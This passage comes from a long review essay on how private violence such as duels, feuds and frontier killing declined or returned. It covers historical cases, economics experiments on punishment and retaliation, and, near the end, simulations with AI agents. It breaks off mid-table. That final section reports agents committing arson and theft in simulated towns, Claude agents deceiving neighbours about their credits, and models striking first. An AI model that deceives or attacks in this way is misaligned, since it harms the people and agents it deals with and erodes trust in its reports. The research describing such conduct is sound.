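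A libel act of 1843 also made the courts more useful by encouraging newspapers to publish apologies. Shoemaker counts libel law, the army rules, the pension policy and changing attitudes among judges as the short-term causes of the duel's end. The last recorded duel in England was in 1852.

Ridicule helped end dueling, though it's hard to say how much. Some Victorians claimed gentlemen gave up dueling once shop assistants took it up. Newspapers had enjoyed printing such stories, including one about two Irish hairdressers whose seconds loaded their pistols with half-boiled potatoes. Masterson, in *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman*, notes that at least one historian of the British duel rejects this explanation. She also warns against assuming that everyone had come to despise duelists.

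In 1862, the Irish member of parliament Daniel O'Donaghue tried to challenge Sir Robert Peel, son of the former prime minister, to a duel over an insult in the House of Commons. *Punch* drew him as a barbarian with a mace, but several London weeklies sympathized with him and blamed Peel. At the same time, newspapers were reporting the court-martial of a Captain Robertson, whose colonel had allegedly tried to force him out of the regiment for not fighting a duel. Refusing to fight could still endanger an officer's career eighteen years after the new Articles of War.

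So R had fallen in Britain, but not to zero. The end of dueling there is good evidence that a practice can end when it stops earning people reputation, even if severe laws had failed to end it. It isn't a clean test, because the army introduced a credible penalty for dueling at the same time as it tried to remove the disgrace of refusing.

### Why France and Germany took longer

In Germany the state itself kept R high. The criminal code forbade dueling, but the army expected its officers to fight when honor required it, and Max Weber observed that the state was in effect imposing a legal duty to commit a crime. The army had great prestige after its victory over France in 1871, and many middle-class men held reserve commissions, so its code spread well beyond serving officers. Prosecutors brought 2,111 cases between 1882 and 1912, but the usual sentence was confinement in a fortress, which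 carried no disgrace, so a conviction damaged an officer far less than refusing to duel.

French dueling survived for almost the opposite reason, because it was no longer very dangerous. One yearbook lists 598 affairs of honor in the 1880s. Seconds settled 167 of them without a fight, and the other 431 led to 16 deaths. The yearbook missed dozens of duels, presumably mostly harmless ones, so the true risk was probably lower. About 60% of the quarrels involved journalists, and these caused only two of the deaths. For an ambitious editor or politician, publicity and a reputation for courage were well worth a scratch on the arm. Georges Clemenceau, later prime minister, fought about twenty duels. Even a modest R was enough to make this kind of dueling worthwhile, and juries were unlikely to add much of a penalty.

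Dueling largely ended in both countries with the First World War. In Germany, defeat broke up the imperial officer corps that had enforced the code. The cause is less clear in France, which won the war and whose politicians and journalists were as quarrelsome as before. Perhaps men who had fought in the trenches, or had avoided them, could no longer prove much with a fencing match. German students still fenced with sharp blades, and in the mid-1930s the Nazi government legalized duels of honor under the supervision of special tribunals. By the end of 1938, party members and officers needed Hitler's permission to duel.

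## Places where the state arrived late or withdrew

Most western European states took centuries to control private violence, and so much else changed in that time that the state's effect is hard to isolate. In other places the state arrived within a few years, or withdrew from an area it had controlled. If state institutions suppress private violence, it should decline after they are established and return if they fail.

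Comparing violence before and after the state arrived can mislead. Governments may prefer to open offices in places that are already rich, accessible and calm, so peace may be a reason the state came rather than a result of its arrival. Officials also bring record-keeping with them, so there are often no figures for the years before they came. Researchers therefore look for cases in which something unrelated to violence, such as a gold deposit, determined whether settlers or the state arrived first.

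### Post offices and duels

American states with denser networks of post offices had fewer duels in the nineteenth century. Jensen and Ramey (2020), in *Going postal*, found that this relationship was strong and consistent. They treat the spread of post offices as a measure of federal power and conclude that people use less violence to settle disputes when the state is stronger.

But a postmaster couldn't arrest a duelist. The historian Cameron Blevins, interviewed by Stanford Magazine, distinguishes the postal service from the coercive side of the federal government, such as the army that killed and removed Native people. According to Bunk, thousands of western post offices closed, moved or changed names between 1848 and 1895, and the post reached far more places than any other government institution. A town could therefore have a post office and almost no other sign of the state.

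Post offices might instead have reduced dueling through communication and trade. *Infrastructure and Development* proposes that postal services lowered the cost of doing business, spread ideas and strengthened social ties. A man with distant customers had more to lose in a duel, and one who read newspapers from other states could learn that people there found dueling ridiculous. But newspapers also carried the insults that started many duels, so better mail could have led to more dueling.

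Counting courthouses and federal marshals separately from post offices would help settle this. Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, traced where the federal government was present over the nineteenth century, so this test may now be possible. Until someone runs it, the link between post offices and duels is only weak evidence that state power ended dueling.

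### Mines that opened before the sheriff came

Mineral discoveries make a better natural experiment, because American prospectors rushed to wherever the minerals were, whether or not there was a government. *The Wild West is Wild* (Couttenier, Grosjean and Sangnier 2017) sorts more than 17,500 discoveries by whether the land already belonged to an organized county. In 217 of today's 3,108 counties, at least one discovery came before the land was part of an organized county.

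They then collected homicide records from 63 counties between 1790 and 1900. The average yearly rate was 24 per 100,000 people in counties with an early discovery, 10 in those with only later discoveries and 7 in those with none. Killings rose after new discoveries only in the counties with an early one.

But only five of the 63 counties had an early discovery, and three of those are in California, so the result may reflect the gold rush more than the absence of a state. Census takers also didn't count people until a county was organized, so the rates can't show how violent the mining camps were before they had a government.

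In the modern comparison, which covers the whole country, an increase of one standard deviation in early discoveries goes with an increase of about 4% of a standard deviation in violent crime in 2000. This association is small, but close in size to the effects of education and income. Later discoveries have no significant association with violent crime today. Couttenier and colleagues got similar results when they compared neighboring counties and when they compared only mining counties. They suggest that miners without a court needed a reputation for violence, that parents passed on this attitude toward violence, and that tolerant juries may have helped it survive.

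The economist Pascual Restrepo found a similar pattern on the Canadian prairies, which settlers occupied between 1890 and 1920. According to his abstract, reproduced in Past Speaks' *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace in the Canadian* (2015), places far from the early forts of the Mounties, Canada's mounted police, were more violent then and still are. To separate the effect of upbringing from that of present-day policing, Restrepo compared professional hockey players on the same teams. Duffy, a reporter for the *Ottawa Citizen*, writes that among 737 players, those born in communities founded more than 100 kilometers from a Mountie outpost spent 24 seconds more per game in the penalty box. However, the Mounties may have chosen sites that differed in other ways, and growing up in a remote town may itself make players rougher.

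Property rights may also reduce violence independently of police. *Property Rights and Violence* (Petach 2025) links the price of fencing to violent deaths in the American West, with a stronger effect where land use was more polarized. A fence can settle a boundary without a judge, so cheaper fences may explain some of the peace that people credit to the state.

### When the state did the killing

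*Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* (Allen, Anderson and Diao, 2026) also uses mine discoveries, this time to study violence between settlers and Native Americans. The data cover more than 200 tribes in 21 western states during the nineteenth century. Deaths were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870. Because mines drew settlers early, Allen and colleagues can compare places that settlers reached before the state with places they reached later. They find that small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government drove most of the conflicts, and that violent deaths ceased when state institutions arrived.

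Fewer people died where the tribe was militarily strong and had a clear hierarchy. Strength would have deterred settlers from attacking. A chief whose warriors obeyed him could also keep a promise of peace, so a bargain with the tribe was worth more.

But the deaths could also have stopped because the settlers had won. By the time a county had a working court, its Native inhabitants might be dead, driven out or confined to a reservation. The data are also uncertain. Friedman (2014) notes that there are no reliable estimates of how much fighting took place in the American Indian Wars, and that disease caused most of the fall in the Native population.

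The killing of Native people in California is especially hard to attribute to the state's absence. The counties where they died may have had few officials, but California became a state in 1850, in the middle of the deadliest period, and its legislature then paid volunteer militias to attack Native people. The federal government later reimbursed much of the cost.

Macleod and Rollason (1997) argue that the lack of any central authority on the Canadian prairies before 1870 allowed a great deal of violence among Native bands, and that Canadian law abruptly ended it. They point out that Native people were heavily underrepresented in the territory's prisons. But the bison herds collapsed during the same years, leaving many bands hungry and dependent on government rations, so they may have stopped fighting partly because they no longer had the resources to continue. Prison registers also don't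 record harm done by the police or the government.

A state can therefore end private violence and still leave people less safe, as the ruler who replaces the bandits does in Konrad and Skaperdas's model.

### Tax offices and the survival of German territories

The earlier account of the German feud left open how much the princes' revenue mattered. *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity* (Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand, 2024) provides the best evidence. It follows 636 territories of the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 to 1789, 39 of which set up a Chamber, a permanent office of trained officials who kept central accounts of the ruler's income. Württemberg was the first in its data, in 1521.

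A Chamber helped a prince collect what people already owed him and track where the money went, without bringing new taxes. Cantoni and colleagues find that territories with a Chamber then spent more on fortifications. An attack normally raised a city's chance of changing rulers by 1.2 percentage points, but by only 0.1 points if the city belonged to a territory with a Chamber. In an average year, 0.13% of territories disappeared through conflict, and adopting a Chamber lowered that risk by about 0.13 percentage points. After a century with a Chamber, a territory had sole control of about 27% more cities than before the reform.

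Cantoni and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that dynasties created Chambers and expanded simply because they were ambitious. Territories weren't growing unusually fast in the decades just before the reform. Having a Chamber made no difference to whether a ruling family died out, which better accounting couldn't influence. And princes tended to create Chambers after the Empire demanded money for its wars, at times that had little to do with conditions in their own territories. These are good reasons, but some of the results disappear if each territory is allowed its own long-run trend.

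This evidence shows that organized revenue made a prince harder to defeat, which supports the view that superior force ended the largest feuds. It may also help explain why lesser nobles stopped feuding, since princes with a Chamber relied less on pawning land and offices to them. In 1561 a Chamber clerk in Hesse complained that most of the local offices were in pawn, and by 1569 the Chamber had redeemed 28 of them. The evidence does not measure feuding itself. Matching the dates of Chambers to a list of recorded feuds would test whether a prince who had repaid his nobles could also make them keep the peace.

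### Why the United States stayed violent

The United States is rich and has powerful police forces and enormous prisons, yet its homicide rate has consistently been three to eight times that of other developed democracies. *Lethal Violence and the Racialized Failure of the American State* (2025) attributes this to the national government's failure to complete a monopoly of force.

According to this argument, murder fell steeply in Europe and Canada during the nineteenth century as national governments took control of violence and gave all men the vote. People who accepted the state as theirs had less reason to settle quarrels themselves. In the United States, federal power was divided among many institutions, and defenders of white supremacy used those divisions after the Civil War to prevent both lasting Black suffrage and national control of violence. In the 1960s the federal government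 secured voting rights but left public safety mostly to states and cities. By the early 1970s, the homicide death rate was 72.9 per 100,000 for Black men and 7.2 for white men.

The American state can reasonably be called weak despite its many prisoners, because punishing killers is a different ability from preventing killings, for instance by controlling guns. But the argument relies on earlier historians for the link between state building and lower homicide and doesn't test it. The United States also differs from other rich democracies in so many ways that comparing national homicide rates can't isolate the cause.

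The American South has long been especially violent, and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attribute this to a culture of honor rooted in herding. Many of the region's white settlers were Scots-Irish herders from lawless borderlands. A thief can take a herd overnight, so a herder without a sheriff needed neighbors to believe that he would answer any slight with violence. On this theory, the culture persisted after herding declined.

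Critics such as the sociologist Colin Loftin have argued that poverty explains much of the regional difference. The herding theory also fits dueling poorly, since southern duelists were mostly planters, lawyers and politicians rather than poor herders. Slavery may be another cause. Southern law let slaveholders beat the people they held and required white men to serve on slave patrols, so the state authorized private violence instead of suppressing it.

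Grosjean, one of the economists who studied the mines, found that Scots-Irish settlement is associated with higher homicide today in the South but not elsewhere. If that is right, the herders' culture wasn't enough by itself to keep homicide high. Their descendants in other regions apparently gave up the violence, perhaps because they had better courts.

### Guns and village courts in Enga

In Enga, a highland province of Papua New Guinea, the state arrived, weakened and partly returned within living memory. Clans there usually have 350 to 1,000 members. A clan might go to war over a stolen pig, a rape or a killing, because it had to show it could defend itself. From about 1850, clans also made peace by paying compensation in pigs, and exchange networks of some 60,000 people gave them a reason to do so.

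From the 1950s, Australian administrators in Papua New Guinea kept the peace by force, but fighting resumed a few years before the country became independent in 1975. In 1974 the government authorized village courts, in which elected local magistrates applied custom with little official direction. For years the clans fought mainly with bows, and few people died.

In 1990 young men began using shotguns and semiautomatic rifles. Clans hired skilled gunmen known as "Rambos", and ambushes replaced open battles. One elder recalled that when he tried to stop a fight, armed youths told him his day had "come and gone".

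Wiessner and Pupu, in *Toward peace* (2012), collected data on 501 recent wars and 129 customary court sessions. University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) gives the average number of deaths per war:

| Period | Deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

Between 1991 and 2010, 4,816 people died in these wars, in a population of 400,000 to 500,000. That is a yearly rate of about 50 to 60 per 100,000, above Eisner's average for fifteenth-century Europe. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, but clans began ending each war much sooner. The share of wars with five deaths or fewer rose from 23% in the early 1990s to 74% in the late 2000s.

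Wiessner and Pupu credit the village courts, which arranged compensation instead of trying to punish offenders. In the state's district courts, only 10% of cases ended in a fine or jail. Cases often failed because witnesses didn't appear. In the intertribal courts, 98% ended in a compensation order, a settlement or an agreement to negotiate. This comparison slightly overstates the intertribal courts' success, because it includes cases where the parties had only agreed to negotiate.

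Exhaustion is the main rival explanation, and Wiessner treats it as one of three causes, along with the courts and Christianity. The village courts had existed for sixteen years when the guns arrived, but they failed to stop the killing. They became effective only after clans had lost their land, schools and gardens and wanted the fighting to end. The courts probably made peace possible, but only once people already wanted it.

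Wiessner and Pupu warned in 2012 that discontented youths and disputes over natural resources could start another cycle of war. They also thought people might stop paying compensation for distant relatives they barely knew. Much of this now looks right. Kabuni, in *Enga tribal violence*, reports 60 deaths in 2023, 49 in February 2024 and up to 30 more in later clashes at Porgera, the site of a large gold mine. Other estimates for 2023 exceed 200, so it isn't clear how close Enga has come to 1990s levels. ReliefWeb's *Enga Province, Papua New Guinea* (2026) describes professional fighters who systematically target civilians.

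State forces have helped, but not reliably. Before one election, the authorities moved security personnel from Porgera to the provincial capital. Fighting in Porgera then got worse and a two-month truce collapsed (Zarriga, *Fierce fighting continues in PNG’s Porgera with death toll reaching 17*). In February 2024, the governor warned the security forces a week before a massacre (Los Angeles Times, *Tribal violence in Papua New Guinea kills dozens of combatants and bystanders*, 2024). Heavy weapons had made it risky for police to enter the battlefields. The security forces also cause casualties. They shot six people and killed one near the Porgera mine that October (PINA, *PNG security forces shoot 6 people, kill 1*, 2024).

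Since 2025 a national judge, Graham Ellis, has tried to combine negotiated peace with state penalties. A war in the Wapenamanda district had killed more than 30 people (NBC PNG, *Ceasefire brings hope as Wapenamanda tribes move towards peace*), so he appointed a senior police officer and the provincial administrator to mediate. Two tribes signed an agreement on November 21, 2025, but fighting broke out again the next day. A week later, in *Re Tribal Fighting in Wapenamanda*, Ellis (2025) ruled that a third tribe also had to comply. He ordered its unofficial leader, a member of parliament, to take all reasonable steps to make it do so. Anyone who broke the agreement could be fined or imprisoned for contempt of court, even if they committed no other crime.

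In May 2026 Ellis ordered a ceasefire between two clans in the Kandep district and gave them fourteen days to reach an agreement. This time police and soldiers were there to enforce the order (Royal Papua New Guinea Constabulary, *The National Court order ceasefire in Kandep over tribal fighting*, 2026). In August the governor was still urging people to give up illegal guns (Dumavi, *Ipatas Backs Gun Amnesty in Enga Province*, 2026).

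### Blood feuds in northern Albania

In northern Albania, a dictatorship suppressed feuding for more than forty years without ending it. Highland families there had long followed the Kanun, a body of customary law that allowed a dead man's relatives to kill his killer or another man in the killer's family. The Kanun also provided for truces and mediation and protected a man inside his own house.

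The communists who took power in Albania in 1944 imprisoned or executed avengers, and feud killings became rare. After the regime fell in 1991, some families resumed older quarrels. Others started new ones, often over farmland that the state had seized and was now dividing up. The police were weak, and many people thought the courts were corrupt. In 1997 the collapse of huge pyramid schemes set off an uprising, and crowds looted hundreds of thousands of guns from army depots.

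Nobody knows how many people died in feuds. Official figures reached dozens of killings a year at their highest, whereas one reconciliation organization put the total since 1991 in the thousands. The police had to decide whether a killing was vengeance or an ordinary murder, and the government had a reason to play feuding down. Some mediators had a reason to exaggerate it, because asylum seekers wanted certificates showing that they were in a feud, and some of these certificates turned out to be false. Death counts also leave out the families in which threatened men and boys stayed indoors for years because the Kanun protected them at home.

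The revival suggests that fear of the communist state had restrained people who still remembered whom they were supposed to kill. But old grievances can't fully explain it, because the land disputes were new and guns had suddenly become easy to get. Official counts of feud killings fell again as the state recovered.

### Strong state or trusted settlement?

In 1990 ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, who were under increasingly harsh Serbian rule and did not trust the state, began a campaign to end their blood feuds. Students and the folklorist Anton Çetta visited bereaved families and asked them to forgive the killers in front of large crowds. They reconciled roughly a thousand feuds within about two years. Families gained honor by forgiving in public, and would have shamed themselves in the eyes of everyone who had watched if they later took revenge. The campaign also had an unusual advantage,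 because people believed they had to unite against Serbia.

Enga's village courts likewise reduced deaths without prisons or a police force of their own. In both places, people around the fighters wanted peace enough to put pressure on them. Such pressure can work without a strong state, but it is weak against anyone who doesn't depend on the people applying it. For example, a hired gunman doesn't need the respect of his employer's neighbors, and a politician may gain from a war that ruins his clan.

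A state with enough force can deal with such people, but its courts achieve little when witnesses won't come, as Enga's district courts show. Ellis's orders are therefore promising, because they let the parties negotiate the terms and have the state punish whoever breaks them. James VI used a similar approach in Scotland, and it worked once his nobles expected him to insist. People in Wapenamanda don't seem to expect the state to insist yet. In January 2026 attackers killed a married couple on the district's border in breach of a police ceasefire, according to NBC PNG's *Two killed as tribal violence rekindles on Western Highlands-Enga border* (2026).

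Private violence can evidently return quickly, within days at Porgera and within a few years in Albania. The American mining counties and the Canadian prairies suggest that it can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Still, not everyone turns to revenge when a state collapses. Most Albanian families stayed out of feuds even in 1997, when the police had practically disappeared and almost anyone could get a rifle.

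## Laboratory experiments on punishment and revenge

In a laboratory, economists can change a single rule, such as whether a punished player may retaliate, and see what people do. They can't rerun Albania's collapse with better courts to see whether fewer families would feud. The players are mostly students with a few dollars at stake, so the results can show whether a mechanism works under easy conditions, but not how violent a society will be.

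### A round in tokens

Most of these experiments use the public goods game, in which a group does best if everyone contributes to a common project, but each player does better by keeping his money. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) gave each of four anonymous players 20 tokens. Every token contributed to the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who had contributed nothing. After seeing the contributions, players could punish each other, and for each token the punisher spent, the target lost three.

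Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth, a free rider, contributes nothing. In the last row of the table, players can also retaliate within the round, which Herrmann and colleagues did not allow.

| What happens | Each contributor ends with | Free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| One player contributes nothing | 24 | 44 | 116 |
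| The other three each give him 2 points | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| He gives each of them 2 points in return | 16 | 20 | 68 |

Punishment leaves the free rider with 26 tokens, when he could have had 32 by contributing. It costs the group 24 tokens, which the group recovers after two rounds if he starts contributing. But if he retaliates, the contributors end up with less than the 20 tokens each of the four players would have kept if nobody had contributed, and the group has 68 tokens instead of 80.

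A selfish player would leave the punishing to others, as in Olson's large groups. If everyone reasons that way, nobody punishes and nobody contributes.

### When nobody can hit back

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play ten rounds of a public goods game in which they could punish each other and ten in which they couldn't. Some stayed in the same group of four, while others got new partners every round. Without punishment, average contributions were 7.5 tokens out of 20 in the fixed groups and 3.7 among the changing partners. With punishment, they were 17.0 and 11.5. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups contributed everything they had, although punishing could no longer bring the punisher any future benefit.

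In 2002 the same two economists published a version of the experiment with 240 students in which no two people met twice. Cooperation still rose, and they traced the punishment to anger at free riders. In the earlier toll example, anger could also make the weak knight's threat credible, if people know that he gets angry enough to fight at a loss.

However, Fehr and Gächter kept punishers anonymous, which made revenge difficult. According to the review *Punishment*, most studies that find a positive overall effect prevent retaliation in some way. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 18 societies that found signs of publication bias in favor of such results. The benefits of private punishment are therefore probably smaller than the published average.

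Punishment can also enforce a custom that does the group no good. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, the project never returned more than players put in, and in one version it returned only 80%. Players in that version contributed 3.4 units a round when they could punish each other and 0.7 when they couldn't. Similar pressure kept British officers dueling, though most would presumably have been safer if nobody dueled.

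### When the punished can retaliate

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a stage to Fehr and Gächter's design. In the new stage, players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those people back. The experiment involved 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London.

Among players who changed partners every round, contributions averaged 3.6 tokens without punishment and about 5.0 with punishment and counter-punishment. In a control session where players could punish but not counter-punish, contributions averaged 10.4, although those players also contributed more without punishment. The samples were small, and one session included four people who never contributed, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

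Players retaliated against a quarter of all punishments, and more than half of the time they used the same number of points as the original punishment. But the fear of retaliation probably did more damage than retaliation itself, because players used only 136 of 1,080 opportunities to punish. Nikiforakis (2008) concludes in the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, that cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they would have without any punishment. The Capuciati faced the same danger when they fought the nobles without the king's army.

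Playing more rounds doesn't seem to solve the problem. Engelmann and Nikiforakis extended the game to 30 rounds and found that punishment raised earnings over time only if players couldn't avenge it.

Retaliation also depends on the number of players. *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012) found few vendettas in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person version of the same problem, but frequent retaliation in groups, especially when the first punishment looked unjustified. In a pair, each player can simply stop cooperating with the other, so paying to punish adds little. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) matched strong punishers with weak ones and found that punishment still did not increase cooperation. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated.

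Letting people talk can limit the damage from retaliation. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, groups contributed more when their members could exchange messages, even though they could still retaliate. This lends some support to the old requirement that a feuder state his grievance before attacking, since a punishment that comes with a reason is harder to mistake for aggression.

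### Punishing the people who cooperate

Herrmann and colleagues ran their experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This "antisocial punishment" was rare in some cities, but in others players punished generous contributors about as much as free riders. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for seven of the cities.

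| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The chance to punish clearly raised contributions in Boston and Melbourne but had no effect in Muscat or Athens. Across the 16 cities, people contributed less where antisocial punishment was more common (a rank correlation of −0.90).

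Revenge seems to explain much of the antisocial punishment. Players didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess it was the high contributors, and those who had lost more to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. A later study in southern Europe, *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, also found that antisocial punishment harmed cooperation in the standard game, but punishment worked well when the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received.

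Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with weak rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that private sanctions and good courts complement each other. If so, private sanctions work best where good courts make them least necessary, which fits poorly with the view that feuding made up for the lack of a state in medieval Germany. But the countries differ in many ways, and antisocial punishment also correlates strongly with a measure of individualism, so the quality of the courts may not be the cause.

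### Vendettas, first strikes and glory

The public goods game always gives players some reason to punish. Experimenters have used other designs to test whether people attack without that reason. In *Pointless vendettas* (2009), two groups of four met for ten rounds, and each player could pay to reduce the earnings of the other group's members. Nobody gained money by doing so. Players attacked in 13% of cases, apparently holding back because they feared retaliation. When the experimenters added a purely symbolic reward, the rate rose to 40%.

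That result shows the effect of the reputational term in the earlier inequality, because the money at stake stayed the same. It suggests that even a prize with no monetary value can outweigh the fear of revenge, which would help explain why severe laws did so little to stop dueling.

Friedel Bolle, Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo (2014) gave each of two players an initial chance of winning a prize and let them attack each other's chances. In two thirds of cases, retaliation led the pair to the worst possible outcome. Cooling-off periods reduced the aggression. Medieval lawmakers had tried similar delays, with the three days' notice in Germany and the king's forty days in France. The experiment is some of the best evidence that these delays could have helped even without a judge.

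Fear can also start a fight between people who have no quarrel. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews a game in which players build up earnings over several rounds and can pay to disable their partner, who then loses his earnings and can't strike back. When both players could attack, the destruction rate was 77.8%, and most of the attacks came in the first round. When only one player could attack, nobody did. In a simpler game, about half of the players struck first when either side could, compared with 4% when only one could. When players could buy a defense instead, most of those who had chosen to strike switched to defense.

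These figures strongly support a monopoly of force, because they suggest that disarming one side removes most of the reason to attack. They also support prevention over deterrence, since a player who can protect himself doesn't need to frighten anyone. But in two other experiments that Jeon and Mago cite, 11% and 15.5% of players used a one-sided advantage to destroy a helpless stranger's money.

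People are more willing to harm others when they can hide their responsibility. In one experiment, players could destroy a partner's money, and doing so cost them nothing. They did it 8.5% of the time when the victim would know who was responsible, but nearly 40% of the time when the victim couldn't tell whether the loss was just bad luck. A feuder who sent a signed letter of defiance made his responsibility known. If the 1495 ban on feuding led attackers to stop announcing themselves, it may have made them more willing to do harm.

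### Choosing to live under sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose between two communities before each of 30 rounds. Members of one could punish or reward each other, while members of the other could do neither. About a third chose the community with sanctions at first, but by the end more than nine in ten had joined it and were contributing nearly everything they had. The community without sanctions had almost collapsed.

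People who dislike punishment may therefore accept it once they see how well others live under it. This suggests that sworn peaces, which lords had to join one by one, could spread in the same way. However, players in the laboratory who stayed out couldn't raid those who joined, whereas Odo of Déols refused the oath at Bourges and still had an army that he could use against those who swore it.

That experiment left punishment to individuals. Kenju Kamei, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2015) let groups vote between private punishment and a formal scheme of automatic fines, and design the fines themselves. The formal scheme was popular and efficient when it was free to set up, but when it carried a fixed cost, private punishment was more popular and worked better. Scottish landowners made a similar choice when they put up with bonds for their men's behavior to avoid paying for a police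 force.

An automatic fine also ends counter-punishment, because it leaves no punisher to retaliate against. Real courts can only approximate this, since someone like Grumbach can still blame a particular opponent.

Two experiments came closer to the models of anarchy. John Duffy and Minseong Kim (2005) had players choose between producing goods and preying on producers, then introduced a state that decided how much to spend on defense. Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson (2008) let people produce, steal and try to agree on a social contract. In both experiments, people kept producing without an enforcer, which suggests that anarchy is wasteful but need not destroy an economy. However, theft in a laboratory takes only tokens, and producers who are robbed can start the next round without injuries.

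### Danger, kin and power

The absence of physical danger limits all of these results. Fehr and Gächter's students went home with about $34 on average, whatever anyone had done to them. Jeon and Mago cite a comparison in which real money slightly reduced the amount people destroyed but did not change the pattern of their choices. The difference between no stakes and small stakes may therefore not matter much, but this is little evidence of how people act when they expect an ambush.

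Laboratory groups are also a poor substitute for kin. Players in arbitrarily assigned groups treat outsiders much as they treat insiders, whereas ethnic and political divisions can make people considerably more destructive. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, destructive choices also rose from about 4% to 13% when people acted as part of a group, because nobody felt fully responsible. Feuding families had both loyalty and shared responsibility, so laboratory experiments probably understate how readily they fought.

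A few researchers have tried to add generations to these experiments. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, groups of ten played in successive "generations". Contributions stayed high when punishing someone cost one cent. At two cents they fell and then recovered after three or four generations, and at five cents they were fairly low after nine generations. A custom of punishing free riders can evidently outlast the people who started it if punishing is cheap enough. But a laboratory generation lasts only ten rounds, and participants do not inherit feuds from their parents.

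The largest omission from these experiments is an enforcer who might seize power. The fines in Kamei's experiment couldn't cancel the next vote, and no player could turn the peacekeeping force against someone who had merely refused to join, as Archbishop Aimon did at Bourges. The experimenter already holds a monopoly of force in every laboratory, because he decides what players can do to each other and pays them what the rules promise.

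## Experiments with societies of AI agents

In a simulated town, AI agents can burn down each other's houses without hurting anyone, so researchers can run experiments that they couldn't run with students. Each agent runs on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The researcher describes a situation in a written prompt, the model outputs an action, and a program works out the consequences. Researchers can replay the same quarrel many times with one rule changed.

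Many of the models are small or cheap, and newer ones have replaced nearly all of them. The experiments are therefore more useful for choosing which mechanisms to test than for predicting what today's best agents would do.

### Towns with laws but no police

*Artificial Leviathan* (2024), by Gordon Dai and colleagues, was an early attempt to produce a sovereign among AI agents. The agents played a survival game in which they could farm, trade or rob each other. They robbed freely at first, then submitted to a single ruler, and conflict declined. Thomas Hobbes gave much the same account of the origin of the state. Language models are trained on plenty of text about Hobbes, so the agents may have been repeating his account.

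Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Agents could talk, trade and pass laws, but also punch, steal and commit arson. They had to keep earning energy or die.

A constitution banned violence, theft, arson and deception. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but no complaint led to a punishment. The town could act against an agent only by a vote with 70% approval. The table combines the paper's count of survivors with crime totals from Emergence AI's web page, *Emergence World*.

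| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

Akkil and colleagues count only 237 crimes in the mixed town, perhaps because they use a narrower definition. They chose the models partly to save money, and they describe one representative run of each town.

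The same unenforced law evidently restrained some models and not others. Survival is a poor measure of peace here, because the Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any and died within a week after neglecting to earn energy. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, examined the published logs and concluded that the other deaths also appear to have come from lack of energy, not from attacks. They add that crime gained the criminals nothing of value, so these agents weren't weighing gains against losses as the earlier inequality assumes.

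The Claude town had no crime, but it had more confirmed deceptions than any other town. Akkil and colleagues found 18 by checking suspicious statements against the credit records. Typically, an agent told several neighbors that it had no credits left and would shut down, when it still had some.

In the mixed town, crimes made up 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. The two Claude agents went from no crimes to three in 8,168 actions. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only three agents in the mixed town ran on Grok, so their roles might explain the drop, and three crimes are too few to show a trend. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The town eventually voted to remove Mira, with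 Mira casting the deciding vote.

### Striking first

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used no town and kept only the danger of attack. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst: attacking an agent that does nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

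Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, both from 2025, and with unspecified versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an attack, with each model's figure calculated from the averages and differences Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents, known end | Two agents, with messages |
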